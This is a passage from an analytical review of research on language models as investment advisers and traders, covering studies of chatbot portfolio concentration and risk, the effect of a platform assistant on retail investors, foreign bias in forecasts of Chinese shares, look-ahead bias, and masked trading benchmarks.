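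The highest possible score also rises with the number of items listed, n, since it equals (n − 1)/n. Gemini 1.5 Flash named only 12 mutual funds, so its score for funds could not exceed 0.92, and it scored 0.90. It scored higher for shares, at 0.94, but the maximum for shares was almost 1. The finding that models are most biased when they recommend shares may therefore come from the longer lists of shares.

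Another difficulty is that companies in the stock market vary greatly in size. Imagine a market of 500 companies in which the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of its size, and so on. An index fund, which holds every share in an index, usually in proportion to each company's market value, would have a Gini index of 0.71 in this market without preferring any company. The sensible baseline is therefore well above 0. Comparing a company's share directly with its weight in the market is more informative. Apple made up roughly 7% of the S&P 500 at the start of 2025, and Qwen-Plus gave it more than four times as much.

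Zhi and colleagues also tried to reduce the concentration by prompting the models to think step by step, answer quickly, act as a fair recommender, or treat each group fairly. On average, these changes lowered the index by only 0.02. The instruction to treat groups fairly worked best, lowering the index by 0.17 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but all four changes raised it for DeepSeek-V3. A lower index would not necessarily have meant better advice, since a model could reach 0 by recommending an obscure mining company as often as Microsoft. It is also odd to ask a model choosing shares to treat groups fairly, and none of the four instructions mentioned diversification.

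The form of the request probably matters more. The prompts for shares told the model to reply with only stock symbols, plus amounts of money if the user had given a budget, so it could not suggest a fund instead. The portfolio prompts did allow other investments, and Qwen-Plus put 65% of the money into mutual funds. GPT-4o favoured savings, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo put most of the money into shares. A model's strong preference for Apple among shares therefore does not show that it prefers shares to other investments.

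### Portfolios recorded day by day

*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) tested whether models' advice makes money by collecting recommendations every day from August 2025 onwards and waiting to see how the shares did. This avoided look-ahead bias, the error that arises when a model is tested on past prices and its training data already includes what happened next. The study used ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which are about a year older than the leading models of late 2026. Some prompts asked for a portfolio that would beat a market index over a year, and others asked the model to actively manage an existing portfolio.

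The portfolios were small and heavily tilted towards technology. ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about twenty holdings and kept 18 to 20% of the money in the chip designer Nvidia, while Gemini's median portfolio held only 4.5 stocks. Semiconductor companies made up 41% of the portfolios on average. The recommended companies tended to be large, with share prices that had risen over the previous year. Their book-to-market ratio, which is the value of a company's net assets in its accounts divided by its stock market value, averaged 0.24, against 0.71 for all the companies in the comparison. A low ratio is typical of companies that investors expect to grow quickly.

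Carlin and colleagues also measured beta, which describes how strongly an investment moves with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 1 tends to move in line with the market. The average here was 1.6, so the portfolio would tend to fall 16% when the market falls 10%. Part of this extra risk must come from the prompt, because an index fund cannot beat the index it tracks, and a cautious portfolio is unlikely to do so in a rising market. Preliminary tests found that the wording and tone of the request made no difference to the answers, but rewording a request does not change its goal. When a later prompt required a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, the models complied, which removed most of the extra risk, though they still chose portfolios near the top of the range.

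Although the prompt did not tell the models to choose famous companies, the ones they recommended had received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company in the database, about 156,800 against 16,500. This comparison exaggerates the role of the media, because the recommended companies were also about fifteen times as large by market value and so had fewer articles per dollar of value. Regressions that relate a share's weight in the portfolio to several characteristics of the company provide better evidence, and they also pointed to media attention as a major driver of the recommendations. They cannot show that coverage caused the choice, since a company may be in the news because its business is doing unusually well.

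Over six months the portfolios returned 1.75 percentage points more than the S&P 500, a statistically significant lead. Carlin and colleagues also compared each share with a group of companies of similar size, book-to-market ratio and recent performance. If a recommended share gains 6% and its group gains 5%, the 1% difference is its abnormal return, which could reflect skill in picking that share over similar ones. The average abnormal return was 0.64%, too small to distinguish from zero, though six months is too short to rule out a little skill. The lead over the index is small for portfolios this risky. If the market returned five points more than cash over six months, we would expect a portfolio with a beta of 1.6 to return eight points more than cash, a lead of three points without any skill. The actively managed portfolios would also have paid for a lot of trading, with a daily turnover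 of 3% for ChatGPT 5.0 and 9% for Claude.

Headlines about successful chatbot portfolios usually lack this adjustment. Euronews (2025) reports that 38 shares chosen by ChatGPT for the comparison website Finder in 2023 had gained nearly 55% after two and a half years, over 18 percentage points more than the average of Britain's ten most popular funds. That gain could have come from owning the kinds of share that did well in those years.

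### Do models favour momentum or reversals?

In the balanced-argument test, all six models sided more often with the contrarian argument. The momentum-heavy portfolios only weakly contradict that result, because the two experiments used mostly different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was in both, but it had almost no contrarian lean. Carlin and colleagues did not track GPT-4.1 or the other models that leaned clearly contrarian, so we do not yet have a good example of a model that both prefers contrarian arguments and fills its portfolio with recent winners.

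Media coverage could explain the momentum even if the model does not expect rising prices to keep rising. Companies whose shares have risen sharply attract reporters and become larger, so a model that recommends the companies it has read most about will recommend many recent winners. A model that recommended Nvidia every day would look like a momentum investor after a year in which the price doubled and like a contrarian after a year in which it halved, even though its recommendation had not changed.

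We could test this by comparing companies with equal coverage. If coverage is the whole explanation, a model should recommend companies whose shares have fallen as often as those whose shares have risen, whereas a model that favours momentum should recommend the risers more often. Daily records can also show whether a model buys more of a share after its price rises. This test must use purchases rather than the size of a holding, because a rising price makes a holding a larger part of the portfolio even if the model buys no more of it. Rising prices could therefore explain some of the increase in concentration that ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) describes in the portfolio ChatGPT managed.

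Some evidence suggests that models do extrapolate from recent prices. Balsinde (2026), summarising a talk by the finance researcher Clifton Green, reports that language models put too much weight on recent returns, even though they demonstrably have information about this error. The work builds on an earlier study in which people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do over the next week. If the result is right, coverage only partly explains momentum, and models' preference for contrarian arguments is harder to explain.

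The models may have leaned contrarian because only the contrarian argument included a rebuttal of the other side, at least in the printed example. A model could extrapolate when it sees only returns and still be persuaded by a well-made case for a recovery. If so, the contrarian lean should shrink or disappear when both arguments include a rebuttal, or when the prompt replaces them with a list of past prices. No one appears to have published this comparison for models from late 2026. Until someone does, the portfolios are better evidence of what models will recommend to users, and neither result establishes that models have a stable trading style.

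### Five measures of portfolio risk

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) made a more ordinary request for advice. Their imaginary user was 15, 30 or 50 years old, had $10,000 to invest, was willing to take few, some or many risks, and asked which products to consider and how much to put into each. The 2023 versions of ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini each answered the request ten times for each of the nine combinations of age and risk, giving 270 portfolios. The paper compared these with a Vanguard fund that tracks shares worldwide.

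| Measure | Chatbot portfolios | World fund |
|---|---|---|
| American companies, as a share of equities | over 93% | 59% |
| Money in the three most heavily traded shares | up to 28% | 9% |
| Money in single shares and actively managed funds | over 51% | 0% |

The portfolios also had higher fees and were more concentrated in particular sectors. They held over 5% more in technology than the world fund, and over 8% more in consumer cyclicals, companies such as carmakers whose sales depend on the state of the economy. The second measure in the table counts the shares that had traded most often in the previous three months, whether their prices had gone up or down. Winder and colleagues call this trend chasing, but it measures attention, and the result fits the idea that models recommend whatever is prominent.

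All five measures came out above the benchmark, but this is weaker evidence of poor advice than it seems. Two of them could hardly have come out below it, because no portfolio can hold less than 0% in active investments and few funds charge less than the benchmark's 0.07% a year. A cautious portfolio can also score as risky on sector concentration. For users who wanted little risk, Copilot's score rose because it put over 46% of the money into government investments, mainly bond funds. Most advisers would consider that portfolio safer than the world fund, which consists entirely of shares.

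The 93% American share is a more serious concern, because it leaves very little protection against a bad decade for American stocks. Some preference for them is understandable, since a user who writes in English and uses dollars may well be American, and many people prefer to invest in their own country. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, also found signs of home bias, although they judged the advice of the 32 models they tested generally suitable.

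Over the 18 months from July 2023, Copilot's portfolios had significantly lower Sharpe ratios than the world fund, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's did not differ significantly from the fund's. Technology shares did very well in this period, which should have helped portfolios that held more of them. Winder and colleagues repeated the request with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and found the same risks, with even more concentration in a few sectors. No one appears to have published a repeat on the models of late 2026.

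One sentence from the user could change ChatGPT's advice considerably, depending on what it asked for. Adding "I don't want to pay any management fees" did little. ChatGPT still put over 48% of the money into single shares and active funds, which is not very surprising, since single shares carry no management fee. A broader request to avoid common mistakes "such as lack of diversification, cluster risks, and active management" cut the share of active investments by over 32%, brought the American share down to about 80%, and lowered trend chasing to a level that no longer differed significantly from the benchmark. ChatGPT could therefore produce a more diversified portfolio but did not do so by default, which is a problem for users who don't know enough to ask for one.

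### What happened to investors who used an assistant

All of these experiments examine only the recommendations. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) tracks what people did after receiving an assistant's answers. In November 2024 Mezzi, a wealth-management platform for American private investors, introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Baldinger linked investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' trades and holdings. Mezzi provided the data, and Baldinger worked for the company as an unpaid contractor, with no financial interest in it.

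In *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), a study of 70,000 pairs of questions and answers, the assistant mostly steered investors towards funds. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When the investor had not mentioned a particular share, about 90% of its recommendations to buy were for funds. Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended buying something, though some of them would have made the same purchase anyway.

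People started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could estimate its effect with a method called difference-in-differences. This method takes the change among people who have just started using the assistant and subtracts the change among others over the same months. Baldinger estimated that the assistant raised index funds' share of new purchases by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta adds that this is about 23% of the earlier level, which implies that the share rose from roughly 33% to 41%. The effect was still there nine months later.

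The comparison removes the influence of events that affect everyone, such as a rising market, but not personal reasons for change. For example, someone who decides to put their finances in order might start using the assistant and buying index funds in the same month. Gupta reports that the two groups were not diverging before the assistant arrived, which rules out a gradual change of habits but not a sudden decision like this.

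A change to the platform's system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before each question, offers a better check. In December 2025 the platform rewrote the prompt to encourage recommendations of specific ticker symbols, and in January it reversed the change. The proportion of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33%, then dropped to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by eight percentage points under the new prompt and fell by the same amount afterwards. A sudden personal decision cannot easily explain both the rise and the fall. However, the turn of the year is an unusual time for investing, and the drop to 6%, well below the original 18%, suggests that the platform did not simply restore the earlier conditions.

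As Gupta describes it, the new instruction encouraged specific recommendations but did not specifically encourage recommending funds. The frequency of recommendations therefore came from the scenario, while the choice of funds probably came from the model, or from other instructions and portfolio data that the platform supplied. Gupta reports the same preference for funds across different models, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it.

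Baldinger estimates that the shift to funds reduced investors' return loss by 0.43 percentage points a year, or $430 on savings of $100,000. For the least diversified investors, the reduction was 1.01 percentage points. Return loss is the expected return that an investor gives up by being poorly diversified. For example, if a handful of shares and a broad index-fund portfolio have equally large swings in value, but we expect the shares to earn 6% a year and the funds 8%, the owner of the shares has a return loss of two percentage points. The estimated reductions are expected gains, calculated from the riskiness of the portfolios, and an investor who kept a few lucky shares could have done better in any particular year.

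### Why the results point in different directions

Model age cannot be the main explanation for the difference in advice, although newer models may give better advice. Carlin and colleagues collected concentrated portfolios from ChatGPT in the same months that Mezzi's assistant, partly based on ChatGPT, was recommending funds. Carlin and colleagues asked for shares that would beat the market, whereas the request to Mezzi's assistant left it free to suggest that the user stop picking shares.

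Other evidence suggests that index funds are now a common default answer. Axios' *ChatGPT loves this bull market. Human investors are more cautious* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would quickly tell a user to invest in the S&P 500. Choukhmane and colleagues collected requests people had written in their own words, and found that GPT-5.2's advice would lead them to hold more diversified funds. Stanford Graduate School of Business adds that the models in this research often recommended Vanguard or Fidelity index funds when users had not asked for specific products. The models thus seem to favour index funds when the request allows them, and famous technology companies when they are asked for single shares.

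The results of Winder and colleagues do not fit this neatly. Their request allowed funds, yet half of the money went to other investments. The request asked for "products" in the plural, in a table with a column for the type of investment, which may have encouraged a mix of investments. To find out, researchers could send the same request to older and newer models, and then to Mezzi's assistant with and without the user's portfolio data. Gupta thinks the portfolio data matter to the effect on investors, because people followed advice more often when it referred to what they already owned.

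The studies also use different standards of harm. Winder and colleagues compare advice with a world index fund, while Baldinger compares investors who use the assistant with what they would otherwise have done. Index funds made up only about a third of these investors' purchases before they used the assistant. The chatbots of 2023 put nearly half of the money into passive investments, so even their advice might have been an improvement for such investors, though the two percentages do not measure exactly the same thing. Following the same advice would have left someone who already owned a world fund worse off.

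The harm from stock-picking advice depends on how many people ask for it. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 private investors and examined 40,000 questions to a chatbot, and found that people mainly used it to gather and interpret information. HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* describes 1.7 million queries on a generative AI platform, where investors moved from broad questions to more targeted ones. These findings suggest that requests for a complete market-beating portfolio are not typical. But someone who asks only about Nvidia's latest results may then buy the stock, which counts of question types don't capture.

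Surveys of losses are of little help here. PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a poll from Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% of 2,000 American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Almost anyone who owns shares will lose $100 at some point, and the figure doesn't include how much people gained or what they would have lost without the chatbot.

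The benefits that Baldinger found also depend on the assistant recommending good products. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the proportion of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot influenced people just as strongly when they learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

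Advice that is good for each person can still cause trouble if everyone receives it. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He (2026) describes the concern that similar answers will lead many small investors to make the same trades at once, so that their individual errors no longer cancel out. Mezzi's assistant did give similar answers, with 54% of its recommendations going to a single Vanguard fund, VTI. That would count as extreme bias on the Gini index, but VTI holds nearly the whole American stock market, so the money reaches thousands of companies. If a thousand people had each invested $1,000 in the portfolio that ChatGPT 5.0 recommended to Carlin and colleagues, up to $200,000 would have gone into Nvidia. If they had bought VTI in late 2025 instead, about $70,000 would have gone into Nvidia, in line with its share of the market.

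## What a model has read about a company: two studies of Chinese shares

To test how much a company's media coverage influences a model, it is better to compare two models that were probably trained on different texts about the same companies than to look at recommendations alone. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) compared OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, both from the first half of 2025. They assume that American sources weigh more heavily in ChatGPT's training text and Chinese sources in DeepSeek's. This is plausible, although neither developer publishes its training text.

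The sample was 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Cao and colleagues gave each model a company's name and stock code, and told it to act as a financial analyst without using current online data. Each model forecast the share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024 and wrote a short description of the business. The researchers scored the description's tone with a dictionary of positive and negative financial words. Both models' training data ended in mid-2024, so it didn't include what happened in December.

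ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.42 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were also higher and its descriptions more positive. Cao and colleagues call this foreign bias, because the American model's output was more favorable to Chinese companies than the Chinese model's. Human investors usually show the opposite, a home bias.

The published averages imply a mean price forecast of about 19.6 yuan for DeepSeek and 22.0 for ChatGPT, while the actual mean was 19.3. DeepSeek was therefore about right on average, and ChatGPT was about 14% too high. ChatGPT's forecasts were too high even though the Shanghai index rose 12.9% in those six months, which should have favored optimistic forecasts.

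Both models forecast single companies poorly. Zhang (2026), in a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*, calculates that DeepSeek missed the actual price by 8.83 yuan on average, over 40% of the average forecast, and that ChatGPT's errors were 12% larger. Such forecasts are too inaccurate to trade on, but a consistent gap between the models across thousands of companies can still reveal a difference in priors. The published earnings figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that DeepSeek's average error was about 2.7 yuan per share, although actual earnings averaged about 0.6 and the models' forecasts about 1. The claim that ChatGPT was also less accurate about earnings is therefore less certain.

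### Did missing news cause the gap?

Cao and colleagues think that ChatGPT missed bad news that appeared only in Chinese. In the two years before the models' training ended, Chinese outlets published an average of 26.9 articles about each company and American outlets 1.7. For negative articles, the averages were 14.6 and 0.8. Wang, Cao and Yi (2026), in slides for *When LLMs Go Abroad*, give the example of a company that received a letter from the Chinese securities regulator about improper accounting and a misleading annual report. A search in Chinese found many articles about the violations. Google News had one article about the company, a generic one that did not mention the violations.

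To test this explanation, Cao and colleagues calculated a news gap for each company:

negative news gap = (C − U) / (C + U)

Here C is the number of negative articles in Chinese outlets and U the number in American ones. A company with 14 negative articles in China and one in the United States has a gap of 13/15, or 0.87. For companies whose negative articles all appeared in China, the gap is 1, and ChatGPT's price forecasts were about 3 yuan above DeepSeek's. Cao and colleagues also calculated the gap for positive articles. For companies whose positive articles all appeared in China, ChatGPT's forecasts were about 0.7 yuan below DeepSeek's.

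This reversal is good evidence for the explanation, because a general enthusiasm for Chinese companies would not depend on which kind of news was missing. But it is only a correlation. Companies that American reporters ignore differ from others in many ways, and the analysis does not account for the possibility that a company's size, for example, affects the two models differently.

The most direct test was to supply the news. Cao and colleagues added summaries of all the available Chinese articles about a company to the prompt and asked both models again. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan and DeepSeek's did not change, which left no statistically significant gap between them. The gap in earnings forecasts also closed. (For tone, the published estimates contradict each other. One has the gap closing, and the other implies that ChatGPT's descriptions became much more negative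 than DeepSeek's.)

The foreign bias is therefore a prior that evidence in the prompt can override. Cao and colleagues go further and conclude that the Chinese news was absent from ChatGPT's training text. They argue that if the news had been present but only weakly learned, the model's old belief would have reduced the effect of the new articles and some of the gap would have remained. I doubt this follows, because two years of news could override a weak prior whatever its source.

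DeepSeek's result is also strange. Its average price forecast moved by 0.002 yuan after it received the articles. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that it had already learned the news, but it may instead have made little use of the articles. Even a well-informed analyst would revise a few forecasts after rereading two years of articles, and the revisions would be unlikely to cancel out so exactly.

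Old prices might also explain part of the gap. The prompt did not state the current share price, so the models had to rely on whatever price they had learned in training. Chinese shares had fallen for most of the previous three years, so a model using an out-of-date price would forecast too high even if it was not optimistic. Two results fit this idea. Taken together, the two models gave higher forecasts, other things being equal, to companies whose shares had done badly in 2023. And when Cao and colleagues let the models search the web, which would usually turn up a current price, the gap in price forecasts shrank by 78%, but the gap in tone shrank by only 44%. Old prices are at most part of the answer, because they cannot explain why ChatGPT described the businesses more warmly. Stating the current price in the prompt would be a simple way to test how much they explain.

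Two further checks are evidence against a general bias in favor of Chinese companies. The two models' forecasts did not differ significantly for 5,844 American companies or for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. Zhang finds the second result puzzling, because a model that will value a nonexistent company may not be using information about particular companies at all. A model probably does use a typical value when it has no information about a company. But the two models' typical values were about the same, so the gap for real Chinese companies must come from something the models associate with those companies.

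Some of the gap depends on the scenario, since writing the prompt in Mandarin reduced the difference in price forecasts by 37% for the same companies and models. The gap was also smaller, at 1.66 yuan, when Cao and colleagues replaced ChatGPT 4.1 with ChatGPT-5 nano, a small model from August 2025. Zhang points out that the study covers one forecast date and compares OpenAI's models with only one Chinese model. No one appears to have repeated the study with the leading models of late 2026. A repeat would be needed to show that the gap depends on the developer's country and is not specific to this pair of models.

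### What hiding a name removes

Cao and colleagues avoided look-ahead bias, but most trading tests replay a past market, because this gives years of data at once. The model may then remember what prices did. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested this by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual American shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the price changes had a correlation of 0.69 with the real ranking. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. A model with this kind of memory could appear to invest very well in a replay of 2022 without analysing anything.

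The usual precaution is masking, or replacing names and sometimes dates with neutral labels. However, this removes the influence of the model's general opinion of the company as well as its memory of what happened. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, distinguish the two using a neutral headline announcing that Google would publish its results the next day. A model that has memorized that the results were poor might classify the headline as bad news, which is look-ahead bias, while one that has learned only that Google generally did well that year might classify it as good news. Glasserman and Lin call the second case the distraction effect, a term that covers every other way in which recognizing the company changes the model's reading of a text.

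They tested GPT-3.5, which is now very old, on two collections of headlines from 2015 to 2022, with about 129,000 and 182,000 headlines. A program replaced each company's name, its abbreviation and up to 20 of its products with "Blahblahblah". The model judged both versions of every headline, and a simulated trader bought shares for a day after good news and sold them short after bad news. The comparison can be written as

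return with names − return without names = look-ahead effect + distraction effect

Remembering what happened next should raise returns, so the look-ahead effect should be positive. Yet in the years covered by the model's training, the trader earned more without names, so the distraction effect must have been negative and larger than the look-ahead effect. For example, if names lowered the return by two points overall and memory raised it by three, then distraction lowered it by five. The harm was greatest for large companies, about which the model presumably knew most.

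In the period after the model's training ended, the difference was no longer statistically significant, except for a borderline result among large companies. Glasserman and Lin infer that most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future. This makes the two effects hard to separate in practice. A model favors Nvidia partly because its training data reflects how far the shares rose, and that preference will distort a backtest on 2019 even if the model can't recall any single day of trading.

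Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, used the same comparison to measure bias for each company. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate passages from Japanese companies' results on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the instructions and once without. The bias is the score with the name minus the score without it.

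This measure has the same ambiguity, because the passages date from 2019 to 2023 and the models may have known what happened to the companies afterwards. A company's name can also be useful information. Sales growth of 5% is good for a railway and disappointing for a young software company, so a careful human analyst would sometimes have a non-zero bias too.

The end of a model's training offers a way to separate the two effects.

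| | Period covered by training | Period after training |
|---|---|---|
| Name shown | Evidence, opinion of the company, remembered outcome | Evidence, opinion of the company |
| Name hidden | Evidence | Evidence |

In the left-hand column, any difference between the two rows comes from both the model's opinion of the company and its memory of what happened, while in the right-hand column it comes from opinion alone. Invented evidence also helps separate the two, because a model cannot remember the outcome of events that never happened. Llama 4 Scout's lean towards buying almost vanished when Park and colleagues, who used invented evidence, hid the company names, so the lean is more likely to come from the model's opinion of the companies than from memory.

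*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) applies the split to recent models, which traded American shares just before 598 earnings announcements. With the company named, an agent based on Google's Gemini gained 0.33% per announcement in the period covered by its training and lost 0.26% afterwards, as we would expect if the profit came from memory. But this was the largest gain in the study, and the largest of many gains usually shrinks when a test is repeated. In another test, GPT-5.6 Luna was given only the stock symbol and the dates. It correctly predicted the direction of 59.2% of the announcements before the end of its training and 53.3% of those after it. Chance could explain some of that drop, and the test on 2022 prices is stronger evidence of memory.

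### Trading shares without names or dates

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used masking to test how models trade the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The models received prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts.

At the start of a run, the software gives every share an alias such as "asset_0042" and replaces dates with a count of days. The aliases stay the same throughout the run so that the model can track its holdings, and change for the next run. When the model asks for data on asset_0042, the software translates the alias into the real stock code, looks up the figures, and hides all names and dates in the result. It translates the model's orders in the same way and carries them out at the next day's opening price. Masking leaves the real returns and price swings unaltered,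 so it changes only what the model can recognise.

The test controls for two kinds of look-ahead. The tools return only data from before the current trading day, so they cannot reveal future prices. The masking is meant to stop the model from remembering those prices. Zhu and colleagues did not rely on telling the model to ignore its memory, because earlier research had found that such instructions fail.

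To check the masking, Zhu and colleagues showed ten models 200 samples of the masked data and asked them to identify the share and the date. The best models named the right share on their first guess 3% of the time, and none got both the share (in five guesses) and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues regard this as close to guessing, although random guessing would name the right share only 0.3% of the time. The best model's guess at the date was within seven trading days 16% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

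A trading model also receives far more than one sample. It trades the same aliases for hundreds of days, and the prompt identifies the market as Chinese. The CSI 300 gained 24% in about two months in the autumn of 2024, and a model trading through that rise could probably work out the date. The masking must still make remembered prices much harder to use, but the check on single samples doesn't prove that it works over a whole run.

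The clearest evidence of a prior comes from a version of the test with no market data. The model was Step-3.5-Flash from StepFun, a Chinese developer that employs several of the researchers. Given only a list of real stock codes, it bought shares and lost a little money, but it kept everything in cash when the list used aliases instead.

When the model was given market data, masking changed the reasons it gave. When it could see the real stock codes, it called Kweichow Moutai, a maker of spirits, a "liquor leader" and another share a "defensive utility", although the data did not mention either business. When everything was hidden, it wrote only about returns, rankings and volatility. However, these explanations do not reliably show why it bought a share. When the names were hidden but the dates were visible, it justified buying one anonymous share by citing strong "fundamental support",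 although it had no information about the company's fundamentals.

Hiding names and dates affected trading differently from model to model. Over two-month periods, it made Claude Opus 4.7 trade more than three times as much but barely changed how much GPT-5.5 traded. Both models' median returns fell by about one percentage point, while those of Step-3.5-Flash hardly changed. In terms of the sum given at the start, this is an interaction between model and scenario. Because some models trade quite differently when the data is masked, their behaviour in these tests can't be treated as their usual behaviour with only their opinions about companies removed.

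### Temperament, skill or luck?

Zhu and colleagues then gave ten models the same masked data, tools and instructions and let them trade from January 2024 to April 2026. The best gained 85% and the worst lost 24%, while the index rose 37%.

To find out where the returns came from, they split each day's return into three parts:

portfolio return = market + style + selection

The market part is what all the shares had in common that day. The style part comes from holding more of a type of share, such as volatile shares or recent winners, on days when that type did well. Selection is whatever remains, and it should be positive if a model can pick shares that do better than others of the same type.

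| Model | Total return (%) | Style (%) | Selection (%) | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3 | +29.2 | −0.7 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3 | +11.8 | −14.9 | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0 | +15.5 | −4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8 | +16.6 | +0.2 | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3 | +26.4 | −7.4 | 44 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9 | +17.5 | −13.7 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | 101 |
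| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4 | +23.1 | −43.0 | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | +27.5 | −61.9 | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | +22.0 | −77.8 | 85 |

The first column is the median of several runs, and the style and selection figures are averages, so the columns do not add up exactly. Turnover is the value of everything bought and sold in a year, as a multiple of the portfolio's value.

Every model had the same information, so the spread must come from the models or from chance. It is not evidence of skill in picking shares, at least among the winners, because only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection figure above zero, and it was only slightly above. Qwen3.6-Plus earned its 85% from a rising market and from holding the types of share that did well.

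Chance probably decided the order of the models in the middle of the table. GPT-5.5, Doubao, Claude and MiniMax finished within five points of each other over more than two years. GPT-5.5 had a median return of 61.3%, but the three parts of its average return add up to only 36.9%. Some of this difference arises because the parts are sums of daily returns, without compounding, but the rest suggests that its runs had very different returns. In Wang's tests on American shares, which lasted about a year each, two runs of the same model finished 5.2 points apart on average, while only 8.7 points separated the best model from the worst in 2026. But the gap of over 100 points between Qwen and Kimi would be hard to explain by luck alone.

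Trading habits partly explain these results. The four models that traded most had the four worst returns. A purchase in this test cost 0.05% and a sale 0.15%, so a turnover of 100 would cost about 10% of the portfolio a year, or 22% over the whole period. For Claude the cost would be about 7%. Readiness to trade is more a matter of temperament than of judgement about shares. But trading costs cannot account for Kimi's selection figure of −78%, so Kimi must also have picked bad shares. Poor returns may also lead to more trading, if a model that is losing money keeps changing its portfolio in search of something better.

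The models also shared some preferences, even though they were not given company names. On average, they strongly favoured shares that had been rising within the trading day and shares near their highest price of the past year. They also slightly favoured volatile shares, which eighteen conventional statistical models trading the same index mostly avoided. The preference for rising shares looks like momentum trading, and fame cannot explain it because the models could not identify the companies. This is some evidence that models favour shares because they are rising, which the portfolios from open requests could not show. However, the tools may have encouraged this. One tool ranks shares by a measure that the model chooses, and in the example that Zhu and colleagues print, the model used it to list the 15 shares with the highest return over 20 days. A model offered a ranking by company profits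 might have bought different shares.

We can't tell from a single period whether such differences between models last. If they come from the models' inherent tendencies, they should reappear in other markets. Wang's benchmark provides a small test of this, because the same models traded American shares from three different years, with names and dates hidden. Each cell in the next table gives a model's average beta and then its average return.

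| Model | 2020: crash and rebound | 2022: falling market | 2026: rising market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.47, +13.7% | 0.46, −8.4% | 0.70, +6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.30, +0.9% | 0.29, −3.7% | 0.35, +7.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.23, +7.4% | 0.01, +1.4% | 0.23, +2.4% |

Gemini had the highest beta in all three years and Haiku the lowest, although Haiku had only one run per year. The models' ranking by return changed each year. None of the 91 runs in Wang's study, with or without names, showed statistically significant skill after he adjusted for market and style. When he replaced each share a model had bought or sold with a random one from the same sector, the random choices did about as well as the model's own. A model's exposure to market risk therefore seems to be a more lasting trait than its returns. These are mid-sized models, and no one appears to have published a masked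 test of the leading models released in November 2026.

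## Whether models have stable attitudes to risk

The models that traded masked American shares showed lasting differences in market exposure. These could reflect stable attitudes to risk, but they could also reflect different beliefs about the market, since a model may hold few shares because it expects them to do badly.

Risk aversion is the degree to which a decision-maker gives up expected return to avoid uncertainty. There is a standard rule for turning it into a portfolio. Suppose an investor puts a fraction w of their money in shares and the rest in something safe, such as a savings account. The shares are expected to earn m more than the safe investment each year, and the standard deviation of their yearly return (their volatility) is σ. On average the portfolio earns wm more than the safe investment, and its variance is w²σ². If γ measures the investor's risk aversion, they choose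 w to maximise

wm − (γ/2)w²σ²

This is greatest when m − γwσ² = 0, so

w = m / (γσ²)

The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) derives the best proportion to hold in risky assets in a similar way. If m is 5% and volatility is 20%, the variance is 0.04. An investor with γ = 2 should hold 0.05/(2 × 0.04), or 62.5%, in shares, and one with γ = 5 should hold 25%. However, an investor with γ = 2 who expected shares to earn only two percentage points more than savings would also hold 25%, so we can't work out an investor's attitude to risk from a portfolio unless we know what they expected.

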